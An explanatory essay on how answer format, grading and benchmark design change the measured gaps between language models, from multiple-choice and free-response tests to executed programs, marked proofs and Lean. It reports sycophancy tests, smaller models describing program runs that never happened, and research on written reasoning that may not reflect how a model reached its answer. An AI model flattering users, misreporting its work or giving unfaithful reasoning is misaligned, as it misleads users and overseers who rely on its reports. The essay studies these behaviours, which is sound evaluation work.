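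The judge may also have applied a different standard. In a follow-up with ten questions, it accepted well-founded uncertainty as safe even though the instructions had told the model to choose a person. If it did the same in the main comparison, it could have passed a response of "it's unclear" to a question whose passage contained the answer, although the matching option would have been wrong. However, a classifier labelled 320 of the 600 free responses as hedging, which is exactly the number of responses to questions that the passage left open. The models therefore seem to have hedged mostly where they should have. Gringras accepts that the comparison can't separate the effect of the format from that of the grading.

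### Where the range did not shrink

Another 70 questions tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. In each, the user expresses a strong opinion and asks for the model's view. The score is the share of answers that resist the pressure to agree. Scores ran from 15.0% to 57.1% with answer options and from 29.3% to 75.0% without them, so the range grew slightly, from 42.1 points to 45.7. Llama 4 Maverick came last in both formats, but the leader changed. GPT-5.2 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 15 points with the options and trailed it by 15 points without them.

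Gringras gives this as an example of format changing how models rank, but the main part of the study casts doubt on it. Opus led GPT-5.2 there by 49.0% to 42.5% on 500 multiple-choice sycophancy questions. GPT-5.2's lead on the 70 questions may be a chance result of which questions were used, and Opus may be the more resistant model in both formats.

Withholding the options for only part of the process had a very different effect. In one set-up, the model split each question into sub-questions and answered them in separate calls, nearly all without the options. It then chose an answer in a final call that included the original question and its options. This reduced the range on the 500 sycophancy questions from 38.0 points to 16.0, because Opus lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 Maverick gained 18.8. Splitting up the question may have caused some of that change, since it also altered how much of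 the user's self-description the model saw.

On 50 MMLU questions, every model scored 7 to 11 points higher when given the answer options, so the gap between any two models changed by at most 4 points. Some of that gain came from three questions whose wording depended on the options. Without those three, the average advantage of multiple choice when the models answered directly fell from 8.8 points to 6.0, which is close to what blind guessing would give.

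Showing the options raised scores on MMLU but lowered them on the bias and sycophancy questions. One likely reason is that a distractor in a sycophancy test is the answer the model is supposed to resist. When the options are shown, the model can agree with the user just by picking that answer, whereas without them it has to write out the agreement itself.

### Chatbots and the day's news

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* tested six chatbots with web search on events too recent for the models to have learned about in training. The chatbots answered five-option questions, in six languages, about BBC stories from the same day. Many of the wrong options were close to the right answer, such as a slightly different figure. To check how much the options helped, the researchers also asked the 150 questions from 6 April 2026 without the options. Some results for Gemini 3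 Pro were missing, which left 850 pairs of answers.

Average accuracy was 86.9% with answer options and about 71% without them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash each lost about 11 points, Grok 4 about 13, GPT-5 about 15, and GPT-4o mini, the weakest, about 21. The gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini therefore grew by about 10 points. The six chatbots ranked in the same order whichever of three language models graded the free responses.

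The link between weakness and a larger loss is less consistent than these five figures suggest. The overall drop implies that the sixth chatbot, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, lost roughly 20 points, although it had scored 90.4% to GPT-5's 85.0% in the study's main test in February. Gemini 3 Pro's figure comes from only 100 questions in four languages, which did not include Hindi, the language in which every chatbot did worst in February. Losses also varied widely by language. GPT-5, for example, lost 32 points on the 25 Arabic questions.

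A rough calculation suggests that GPT-4o mini used the options less well than Gemini 3 Flash, although the researchers suggest that it depended unusually heavily on eliminating them. If the chatbots' multiple-choice scores were the same in April as in February, Gemini 3 Flash could answer about 84% of the questions without options and GPT-4o mini about 48%. With the options, Gemini 3 Flash would get right about 72% of the questions it had failed, and GPT-4o mini about 41%. But GPT-4o mini had over three times as many failed questions on which the options could help. The smaller models on the medical exams also used the options less well but had more failed questions.

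One of GPT-5's answers from February shows how the options can help a chatbot that hasn't found the right source. The question was about the rate of gun licences in British Columbia. GPT-5 used other figures to calculate a rate of about 6.05 licences per 100 people, compared this with each option, and chose "about 6,240 gun licenses per 100,000 people", which was correct. Its own figure was 3% too low, and without the options a grader might well have rejected it.

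These chatbots probably differ mostly in how well they search. In the February test, 71.5% of errors occurred because the chatbot found nothing relevant or found a source with different details. Switching off web search lowered accuracy on the English questions by 31 to 46 points. The larger gap without answer options is therefore good evidence that the chatbots differ in finding facts, but weak evidence that they differ in problem-solving.

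### A model and its pruned copy

Pruning removes some of a model's parameters so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Developers often rely on multiple-choice tests to check that the pruned model still works. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) investigated whether such tests miss some of the damage.

They pruned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using a method called Wanda. Wanda estimates how much each parameter matters from its size and the strength of the signals passing through it, then removes the least important ones. The researchers removed half of the parameters and did not retrain the model afterwards. They tested it before and after pruning on TyDiQA, which asks short factual questions about passages in several languages. For free response, the model wrote a few words, and a program checked whether they contained the reference answer.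 For multiple choice, the researchers used separate scoring with four options.

Their paired test used only questions that the intact model answered correctly in both formats, so both formats started at 100%. They then pruned the model and asked the same questions again. On 28.1% of them, the pruned model still selected the right option but no longer produced the right answer. The share was 12% in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali. Across languages, the share was 38.7% for Mistral-7B and 49.6% for Phi-3-mini, two models from other developers.

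One of the questions was "When were the Azores discovered?" The intact model wrote "Around 1427". The pruned model wrote "the 15th century", although it still selected "Around 1427" from the options. Its written answer is vague rather than false, but the program marked it wrong. A program that looks for the whole reference answer would also reject "1427" without "Around". The researchers report that they reached the same conclusion with two other ways of comparing the texts, one of which gives partial credit for shared words.

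The 28.1% also includes some ordinary instability. On a fixed subset of the questions, the model's free-response accuracy fell by 9.1 points, from 46.9% to 37.8%. Losing 28.1% of the questions in the paired test would by itself have lowered accuracy by roughly 10 to 13 points, so the pruned model must have correctly answered some questions that the intact model got wrong, which the paired test leaves out.

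Average scores include both gains and losses, and they still show more damage in free response. Pruning lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 3.2 points, from 90.0% to 86.8%, but the drop was almost three times as large when the models had to write the answer. The original distractors were answers to other questions in the same language. When Wen and colleagues replaced them with answers spelled more like the right one, pruning still lowered multiple-choice accuracy by only 2.9 points, so easy distractors don't explain the difference between the formats.

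On questions where the pruned model could select the right answer but not write it, the answer's first token usually still ranked near the top, with a median rank of 3.5. In free response, the models always wrote the most probable next token, so an answer whose first token fell from first place to third did not appear. When the researchers let each model make ten attempts with some randomness, the right answer appeared at least once on 57.0% of questions for the intact model and 56.3% for the pruned one.

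Adding one solved example to the prompt also reduced the free-response gap between the two models, from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. The larger gap in free response affects someone who asks a question once, without an example, but it isn't a fixed measure of how much knowledge pruning destroyed.

The pattern also depends on the model. In Qwen3 models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, pruning reduced multiple-choice accuracy at least as much as free-response accuracy, relative to how far each could fall, so multiple choice did not understate the damage.

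Wen and colleagues also checked whether a list of options helps just by showing what sort of answer is required. Without a list, 46.9% of the written answers were right. Listing three distractors lowered this to 42.2%, while listing the right answer with them raised it to 75.8%. The distractors may have misled the model as well as showing it the form of the answer, so the test doesn't isolate the value of knowing the form. But the results make it unlikely that knowing the form explains much of why the options helped on these questions.

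### Exams and open tasks in Southeast Asian languages

In an older comparison, *SeaExam and SeaBench*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found larger differences in free response. They tested nine models with 7 to 9 billion parameters in Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. SeaExam has 5,451 four-option exam questions. SeaBench has 300 open-ended tasks, and GPT-4o rated the responses from 1 to 10. After the researchers converted these ratings into the share of responses with a high score, the deviation across models was 1.37 times greater on SeaBench than on SeaExam.

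They attribute this to the format, but the questions and scoring differ too. SeaExam also gives the models three solved examples, while SeaBench gives none. The deviation also depends on what counts as a high score. Even apart from these problems, correcting the four-option scores for chance would multiply their deviation by 1.33 and remove almost all of the difference.

### What separated the models

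The table puts the gaps from the three 2026 studies on the scales used earlier. The news figures are estimates that combine the February multiple-choice scores with the April drops. The BBQ log-odds add half an answer to both the right and wrong counts, because a score of 100% has no finite log-odds. Chance correction does not suit the sycophancy questions, because a model that chooses a wrong option there is often agreeing with the user rather than guessing.

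| Models compared | Gap with options | Gap with options, chance-corrected | Gap in free response | Gap in log-odds, with options → free response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BBQ, best and worst of five | 6.7 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 1.09 → 1.97 |
| Sycophancy, best and worst of five | 42.1 | – | 45.7 | 2.02 → 1.98 |
| News, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o mini | about 27 | about 33 | about 37 | about 2.3 → 1.8 |
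| TyDiQA, intact and pruned Qwen3-8B | 3.2 | 4.3 | 9.1 | 0.31 → 0.37 |

In percentage points, removing the options narrowed the gap on BBQ, where the models differed mainly in how often an option drew them away from an answer they could have given. It widened the gap on the news test, where the models differed in their ability to find the answer, and in the pruned-model comparison, where they differed in their ability to put it into words. In those two cases, the options had supplied part of what the weaker model lacked. On the sycophancy questions, the models differed greatly in how readily they agreed with the user in both formats.

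In log-odds, the BBQ gap grows and the news gap shrinks, so the direction of both changes is uncertain. Only the gap between the intact model and its pruned copy grows on every scale, and in log-odds the increase is small.

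## Calculations that are run and proofs that are marked

Even when a model answers freely, graders usually judge only its short final answer. In some subjects they can check more of the work, by running the model's calculation on a computer or having a mathematician mark its proof line by line. Researchers have also scored some of the same models on multiple choice or final answers, so readers can compare the gaps between models under each kind of grading.

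### Running the model's calculation

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, built a test from 436 problems in 13 textbooks, mostly about the atmosphere. One problem asks for the concentration of sulphur dioxide over a city 13 km long. The wind blows along the city at 4 m/s, the air mixes evenly up to 1.5 km, the incoming air already holds 10 micrograms per cubic metre, and each square metre of the city emits 4.5 micrograms a second. The model has to write a short Python program that computes

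c = b + qL/(uH) = 10 + (4.5 × 13,000)/(4 × 1,500) = 19.75 micrograms per cubic metre.

The evaluator runs the program and accepts any result within 5% of the reference, here from about 18.8 to 20.7. If a problem asks for several quantities, all of them must be right. If the program doesn't run, the model gets the error message and can try again, up to five attempts in all. It can't try again if the program runs but gives a wrong answer.

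The score still depends only on the numbers, so a program with a faulty method can pass if its answer is close enough. But a model can't earn credit for a calculation it only claims to have done. Ran and colleagues found ten responses that described program runs that never happened, all from smaller models.

### The same problems with options and with a program

To compare this with multiple choice, Ran and colleagues used AtmosSci-Bench, an older four-option test with 67 problem templates and ten sets of numbers for each. Models chose a letter when they were given the options and wrote a program when they weren't. An audit found that 19 templates had faulty answer keys or were badly posed, so the table also gives scores on the 480 sound problems. The multiple-choice scores for DeepSeek R1, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B come from the AtmosSci-Bench paper, which reports scores only for the full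 set.

| Model | Options, all 670 | Program, all 670 | Options, 480 sound | Program, 480 sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, reasoning | 94.5% | 60.0% | 96.5% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek R1, reasoning | 88.5% | 53.0% | – | 70.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.1% | 43.3% | 90.0% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 49.6% | 85.8% | 66.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.3% | 27.2% | – | 37.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.0% | 19.3% | – | 25.4% |

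On the full set, every model scored 30 to 45 points lower when it had to write a program than when it chose from options. Strict grading explains little of this difference, since raising the tolerance from 5% to 20% added only 2 to 3 points. With the looser tolerance and a correction for guessing, the difference is still 20 to 39 points. Removing the faulty problems reduces it to between 12 and 27 points for the three models with multiple-choice scores on the sound problems.

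Judging from the scores, the three models' programs matched the key on only 7% to 14% of the faulty problems, yet the same models chose the keyed option on 66% to 89% of them. When a model's program was far off, the model often gave the same wrong value in its multiple-choice response and then chose the nearest option.

All of this shows that the options inflate scores. The gaps between models are less clear-cut.

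| Best and worst of | Gap with options | Gap with options, chance-corrected | Gap with a program | Gap in log-odds, options → program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six models, all 670 problems | 37.5 | 50.0 | 40.7 | 2.83 → 1.84 |
| Gemini, V4 Flash and GPT-5.5, all 670 | 14.4 | 19.2 | 16.7 | 1.52 → 0.68 |
| The same three, 480 sound problems | 10.7 | 14.3 | 20.6 | 1.56 → 0.97 |

The program format narrows the chance-corrected gap when the faulty problems are included but widens it when they are removed, because faulty keys push the program scores together, as unclear questions do in free response. The same probably holds for all six models. Their program scores are 52.9 points apart on the sound problems. If removing the faulty problems raised Qwen's option score by 2 to 6 points, as it did for the three models with known figures, the chance-corrected gap with options would be 45 to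 50 points. In log-odds, the gap is smaller with the program format in every case.

A change in rank between the two formats is harder to explain away. On the sound problems, V4 Flash scores 4 points higher than GPT-5.5 when the models are given answer options, but 8 points lower when they write a program. Neither model was using its reasoning mode.

Weak programming could produce such a swap, because a model may know the physics and still write bad code. Ran and colleagues checked this on their own 436 problems by letting some models answer in prose. GPT-5.5 scored 90.8% with a program and 88.1% in prose, while V4 Flash scored 81.7% and 83.1%. Programming therefore widened GPT-5.5's lead over V4 Flash by about 4 points, much less than the 12.5-point swing between the two formats. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B had no such check, so weak coding may explain some of their losses. ClimateGPT-13B,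 a model specialised in climate, scored 0.8% with a program and only 3.7% in prose, so coding was clearly not its main problem.

Many textbook problems supply the formula or constants that a student needs. In another experiment, Ran and colleagues removed these from 169 problems. The strongest of four models lost 1.8 points and a model with 9 billion parameters lost 18.5. The spread grew from 10.3 points to 27.0, which suggests that the supplied information had hidden a difference in the models' knowledge.

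*CESBench* (2026), a test of cryptographic engineering for small devices, also found that models differed more on coding tasks than on multiple choice. The standard deviation of eleven models' scores was 17.7 points on coding and 5.1 on multiple choice. But the tasks were different, and the models averaged 93.3% on multiple choice, which left little room for higher scores.

### How invalid work reaches a right answer

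A model can reach a correct answer by an unsound method. Ran and colleagues changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method would give a particular wrong result. Of the problems it had solved in their original form, the best configuration failed 3% once they were altered, and the worst failed 36%. The best models had a slight advantage, because the researchers kept an altered problem only if a leading model could solve it. Still, some of the weaker models' correct answers to the original problems evidently came from applying a familiar formula without checking whether it fitted.

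The same thing happens in mathematics. Suppose x, y and z are non-negative and add up to 1, and the task is to find the largest possible value of xy + yz + zx. A model might assume that the maximum occurs when all three are equal, which gives 1/3. That is the right answer, but the assumption needs a proof. The same assumption also gives 1/3 for x² + y² + z², but there 1/3 is the smallest possible value and the largest is 1.

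Let v be the share of problems that a model solves with valid work, and h the share of the others on which it still gets the right answer. Its final-answer score is

v + (1 − v)h.

This is the earlier formula for multiple choice, with lucky or unjustified answers in place of help from the options. If one model has v = 0.80 and h = 0.40, and another has v = 0.60 and h = 0.70, both score 88% on final answers, but their scores differ by 20 points when the work is marked.

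For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took competition problems with final answers, kept the solutions whose answers were right, and had people with experience of olympiad mathematics judge the reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini had similar final-answer scores. Requiring a valid proof lowered Gemini's score by about 8 points and o3's by almost 30. Both scores come from the same solutions, so this is much cleaner evidence than a comparison of two separate tests.

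Whether scoring by final answers generally hides or exaggerates the gaps between models depends on which models reach more right answers through invalid reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues found in 2024 that the difference between answer accuracy and sound reasoning grew with model size, so final answers would overstate the ability of larger models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the opposite on its own problems, where the difference shrank for the largest and best models, so scoring by final answers would favor the weaker ones.

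### Final answers and proofs on IMO-Bench

The best-known comparison comes from *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, a Google DeepMind paper by Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025). It introduced IMO-Bench, named after the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One part of the benchmark has 400 problems with short answers, and another has 60 problems that require full proofs, 30 basic and 30 advanced.

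Human experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, the scale used at the olympiad. The guideline gives 7 for a complete and rigorous proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results, and 0 for nothing of value. The experts could also use the marks in between. The percentages for proofs below are shares of the available marks.

| System | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
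| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini Deep Think, olympiad version | 80.0% | 89.0% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8% | 83.8% | 37.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2% | 55.2% | 17.6% |
| o4-mini | 67.9% | 37.6% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 59.0% | 20.0% |
| o3 | 61.1% | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8% | 29.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.8% | 33.3% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 45.8% | 19.5% | 7.1% |
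| DeepSeek V3 | 37.0% | 18.6% | 4.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% | 27.1% | 4.8% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22.3% | 11.9% | 2.9% |

The spread is 57.7 points on final answers, 77.1 on basic proofs and 62.8 on advanced ones. In log-odds, it is 2.6 on final answers and about 4.1 on both sets of proofs. The spread on advanced proofs depends heavily on the top system, though. Without that system, the spread is 50.8 points on final answers and only 34.7 on advanced proofs, where most of the others score near zero. Google used these benchmarks while developing the top system, which may have favoured it.

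Some pairs of models with similar scores on answers have very different scores on proofs. R1 and o3 differ by 0.3 points on answers and by 26 on basic proofs. Grok 4 is slightly ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on answers but 37 points behind on basic proofs. Claude Sonnet 4 and R1 show the reverse pattern, differing by 2 points on basic proofs and by 38 on answers.

The two parts use different problems, so marking the work can't account for all of these differences. A system may be strong on problems with short answers and weak on problems that ask for a proof. Dekoninck and colleagues also found that o3 had many more invalid solutions than o4-mini, but o3 is 17 points ahead on IMO-Bench's basic proofs. Proof marking can separate models with similar answer scores, but one set of proofs isn't enough to establish which of them reasons better.

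These systems are now old, and scores have risen a great deal. LLM Stats' *IMO-AnswerBench* (2026) lists DeepSeek V4 Pro Max at 89.8% on the final-answer part as of June 2026. Scores on the advanced proofs still varied widely in March, when Wizwand's *Mathematical Proof on IMO-ProofBench* listed a system called Aletheia at 91.9%, Gemini 3 Deep Think at 76.7% and GPT-5.2 Thinking at 35.7%.

*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, summer 2026) also found wide gaps between models, this time on harder proofs. It tested eleven model configurations on 245 university-level problems. Scores ranged from 20.5% to 64.5% on the undergraduate problems and from 2.2% to 48.9% on the doctoral ones. GPT-5.2 was 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2 on the undergraduate problems but 2 points behind on the doctoral ones, so the ranking depends on the level even when the format stays the same.

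*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025), which has since been updated with newer models, is a test made up of research problems from working mathematicians. Many of the problems have follow-up questions with a single answer, so marks for the main solution can be compared with scores on closely related questions. One problem asks for a general formula for the number of graphs of a certain kind, and its follow-ups ask for the number in three specific cases. A model can answer the follow-ups by computing a long sum, without finding the formula. Grok 4 submitted such a sum as its solution and got 2 marks out of 3, while GPT-5 found the formula and got full marks. Across the 40 problems with follow-ups, the correlation between the marks for the main solution and the follow-up scores was only 0.51.

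### How well graders agree on a proof

Marking a proof takes more judgement than checking a number, so graders disagree more. Dekoninck and colleagues asked only whether each proof was correct. Two human judges agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that both had marked. If each judge errs independently at a rate p, then

(1 − p)² + p² = 0.904,

which gives p of about 5%. Errors at that rate would shrink a true gap of 20 points to 18.

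Partial marks are less consistent. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, put deliberate errors into solutions to six olympiad problems and had two experts mark the results from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark 58% of the time and were within one mark 85% of the time. The root-mean-square difference between their marks was about 1.1. If the differences are independent from problem to problem, totals for a six-problem contest would typically differ by 1.1 × √6, or about 2.7 marks out of 42. None of the 20 models tested as graders agreed with the experts as well as the experts agreed with each other.

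Automatic grading works much better for averages than for individual proofs. Luong and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark proofs using a reference solution and marking guidelines for each problem. Across 14 systems, its average marks correlated with the human averages at 0.96 on the basic proofs and 0.93 on the advanced ones. Some of its errors cancelled out over 30 problems. In a harder test, models had to sort individual proofs into four grades without a reference solution or guidelines, and the best got only 54% right.

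Models that grade proofs often accept flawed ones. Kong and colleagues tested models on 888 proofs, selected partly because graders found them hard to judge. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 96.4% of the valid proofs but rejected only 37.9% of the invalid ones. If it made errors at these rates when grading two models' proofs, it would shrink a true gap of 20 points to about 7, by the earlier formula for an unreliable matcher. GPT-5.5 at its highest effort was stricter and would shrink the gap to about 10 points.

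Kong and colleagues scored their own benchmark with a grader trained on expert annotations, and accepted a proof only if eight separate passes all approved it. Such a rule can make even a lenient grader much stricter. With Claude's rates and fully independent passes, it would accept 75% of the valid proofs and 2% of the invalid ones, so the 20-point gap would appear as about 14 points. In practice the passes make some of the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

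A grader's error rate can also differ between the models it marks. Dekoninck and colleagues found that three of four models were worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs. Using a model to grade both its own proofs and those of other models may therefore distort the gap between their scores in ways that no single correction can fix.

Small marking errors can matter near a threshold. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that official graders at the 2026 olympiad gave a system based on NVIDIA's Nemotron models 30 marks out of 42, one above the cutoff for a gold medal. Two automatic graders gave it about 32.

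### Proofs that a computer checks

Having models write their proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step, avoids these disputes. Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the proof part of IMO-Bench, uses this method. According to the research group Epoch AI, it has 100 private problems at advanced undergraduate or graduate level, and a proof gets no credit unless it passes the checker. Models can search a library of known results and run code while writing a proof.

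Even a perfectly graded test can fail to separate models. By 29 October 2026, four systems, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, had scored 100% on ProofBench and at least four more had scored 99%, so the benchmark can no longer distinguish them.

Lean also requires a skill of its own, as lettered options and Python do. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues compared ordinary and Lean proofs on PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary proofs for almost 83% of the problems they used, while the best specialised Lean model they considered solved less than 19% of the benchmark. At that time, a low Lean score was poor evidence that a model was weak at mathematics. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that its system has since solved all 672 problems in the Lean version and all six problems from the 2026 olympiad. On Lean-Eval, a set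 of 304 research-level problems, the system solved 251 and three other systems solved between 156 and 200.

Lean can verify a proof of the statement it is given, but it can't check whether that statement faithfully translates the original problem. If the translation is easier than the original, a valid proof of it doesn't solve the original. *Magenta* (2026) therefore adds a final judge that compares the Lean statement and proof with the original problem and informal solution. The judge marks the proof incomplete if something substantial is missing.

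Scores on long tasks also depend on the software that manages a model's attempts. GPT-5.6's official score on Lean-Eval was 112, compared with the 251 reported in *Humanize Olympiad Agents*. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) had five models write proofs in ordinary language for the 2026 olympiad and gave no credit for a proof with an essential step missing. Models graded the proofs, and three past medallists reviewed the grading. Claude Fable 5 scored the full 42 marks both in its developer's own software and in AutoFyn. GLM 5.2 scored 20.7 in its developer's software and 32.0 in AutoFyn, so its gap to Claude shrank from 21.3 marks to 10.0 though neither model changed.

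## What a direct test of problem-solving has to measure

A test without answer options still measures skills other than problem-solving. A model that writes its own answer has to state it precisely enough for a grader to assess, and one that answers in Python has to write code that runs. A direct test therefore needs evidence that its scores depend almost entirely on problem-solving.

### Construct validity

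Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability that its makers want to measure. Psychologists developed formal ways to assess it for things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Two of these check whether tests of the same ability agree (convergent validity) and whether tests of different abilities diverge (discriminant validity).

Suppose researchers give the same models mathematics and history questions, each in multiple choice and in free response. If the scores mainly reflect the subject, scores on the two mathematics tests should correlate more strongly with each other than with scores on either history test. If the multiple-choice mathematics scores instead correlate more strongly with the multiple-choice history scores, the format affects the scores more than the subject does.

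Agreement here usually means correlation, which is a poor measure of the size of gaps between models. If a format doubled every gap, its scores would still correlate perfectly with the original scores.

Language models also differ enormously in size, and larger models tend to be better at almost everything, so scores rise together even on tests of unrelated abilities. If size accounts for 80% of the variation in each of two abilities, and nothing else connects them, the two abilities will still correlate at 0.80. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate size from ability by combining two approaches. Psychologists' factor models explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities, but with language models the dominant factor seems to be little more than size. Scaling laws predict performance from size but don't account for measurement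 error. In the combined model, size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, with some error. On results from a public leaderboard of open models, the combined model removed the dominant size factor and predicted scores on unseen tests better than the scaling-law approach did.

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used the answers of 1,000 open models to fit the kind of S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues used, but for single questions instead of whole benchmarks. When they modeled ability in science and mathematics subjects separately from ability in all other subjects, the two abilities correlated at 0.965. Even with a correlation this high, picking the top 50 models by total MMLU score would miss about 11 of the 50 best at science and mathematics.

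Paquin and Jain's other conclusion, that MMLU mainly tests factual recall, is harder to accept. The two abilities share 93% of their variance, and the measures of complexity that Paquin and Jain took from the questions' wording explained less than 4% of the variation in difficulty. Questions in both groups of subjects also have four options, so skill at using the options could raise the correlation between the groups, and this design can't detect that effect.

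Benchmark papers often don't report checks of validity or statistical uncertainty. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from papers at leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), 35.2% compared the benchmark with similar ones, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Some free response appeared in 46.4% of the benchmarks and some multiple choice in 40.0%, so multiple choice can't explain all of these weaknesses.

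Bean and colleagues examine in detail GSM8K, a free-response set of school mathematics problems. Its makers wanted to test reasoning, but the problems also require arithmetic, so they gave their own model a calculator. Bean and colleagues recommend building the calculator into the test, because otherwise one model may score higher than another because only it had one.

### Seven requirements and one puzzle

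The evidence from the different formats suggests seven requirements for a direct test.

| Requirement | Reason | How to measure it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model produces the answer unaided | Options and tools can supply part of the solution | Give the stem alone, with the same tools for every model |
| The steps support the answer | Invalid work can reach a right answer | Check each step with a program or an expert |
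| Success carries over to new versions | The model may have memorised the original | Change a condition, or generate new problems |
| Success repeats across attempts | One right answer may be luck | Run each problem several times |
| The model recognises when it cannot solve the problem | People need to know which answers to trust | Deduct marks for wrong answers but not for declining |
| Difficulty spans the range of models | Problems that every model solves, or none does, cannot separate them | Grade the problems by difficulty and report results at each level |
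| The scale makes gaps interpretable | The same difference in ability can produce a large or a small gap | Report a quantity with a practical meaning and a margin of error |

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a convenient example for this list. Disks of different sizes sit on three pegs, and the solver must move them all to one peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes it among 44 tasks for which a program generates new problems and checks the solutions.

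A multiple-choice question might ask how many moves it takes to solve the Tower of Hanoi with three disks. A model can choose 7 by remembering the formula 2ⁿ − 1, even if it can't solve the puzzle. A direct test asks for the moves themselves, so the model can't get credit for guessing the number of moves. A program replays the moves and checks that each is legal and that the disks end up on the right peg.

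A tester can change the Tower of Hanoi puzzle by starting with the large disk on peg A, the medium one on B and the small one on C, and asking the model to move all three to C. The shortest solution takes five moves: small to B, large to C, small to A, medium to C, small to C. A model that recites the well-known seven-move solution will begin by moving a disk from A to C, which is illegal here because it puts the large disk on the small one. Testing the model on several newly generated positions then shows whether it succeeds repeatedly.

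The evaluator can test whether a model recognises its limits by letting it decline to answer and deducting marks for illegal solutions. The evaluator can also ask it to solve the changed version in four moves, which is impossible. These test slightly different things, because a model may detect that a problem has no solution but still be poor at detecting its own failures.

Adding disks makes the puzzle longer, from 7 moves with three disks to 255 with eight, so small differences in error rate add up, as they did with the lists of 100 sentences. If one model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and another 99%, their success rates on the whole puzzle will differ by 6 percentage points with three disks and 70 with eight. A more stable measure is the number of moves at which a model still succeeds half the time. This is about 693 for the better model and 69 for the other, a tenfold difference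 that matches the one in their error rates.

A serious weakness of the puzzle is that the general method for solving it is very well known. Long towers therefore mainly test whether a model can carry out a known procedure without mistakes. Srivastava and colleagues reasonably count learning such general strategies as genuine learning, but a test of problem-solving also needs problems for which the model has to find the method itself.

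*BeyondBench* also limits each problem's size so that the solution fits within a model's maximum output, such as eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi for a limit of 32,000 tokens. Models are then not marked wrong for running out of space, but those with different limits may face problems of different difficulty. The gaps between models also depend on whether they can use tools. Without tools, GPT-5's overall accuracy on *BeyondBench* fell by 17% and GPT-5 nano's by 44%, so the two models look much closer when both have tools.

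### Whether to grade the written reasoning

In a few problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi, the answer is the sequence of steps. For most others, the evaluator has to decide whether to grade the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and researchers disagree about how reliable that reasoning is as evidence.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues for grading a model's reasoning, which it defines as a search in which the choice of each step, and the decision to stop, depend on what the search has found so far. A model can also reach a right answer in simpler ways. It needs only memory to name the fallacy that treats a lack of evidence as proof. When asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are, it can choose "populated areas" just because it associates that phrase with "people". The final answer doesn't show which method the model used.

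In theory, a long search should leave a written record. A single pass through a standard network allows only a limited number of sequential steps, while a search may need any number. A model can keep going by writing intermediate results and reading them back.

The main objection, which Nwadike and colleagues attribute to several groups of critics, is that this record may not show how the model reached its answer. Turpin and colleagues argued in 2023 that a written explanation can be a justification made up afterwards. Lanham and colleagues found the same year that answers can stay the same when someone shortens the reasoning or inserts errors into it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues raised similar concerns about reasoning models.

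Nwadike and colleagues reply that some of these tests are too strict, because they require a model to mention everything that influenced it. They propose measuring faithfulness and validity separately. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on, and valid if its steps are correct and consistent with the conclusion.

An evaluator can test faithfulness by changing a step in the model's record. In the ordinary three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the third move puts the small disk on top of the medium one. The evaluator can edit that move so that the small disk goes back onto the large one, then ask the model to continue. A model that relies on the record should first move the small disk out of the way, whereas one reciting a memorised solution will try to move the large disk with the small one still on top.

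Validity matters more than faithfulness for comparing problem-solving, because a correct proof is a correct solution even if the model found the idea in a way the proof doesn't mention. Faithfulness matters more for explaining why a model acted as it did or predicting what it will do next.

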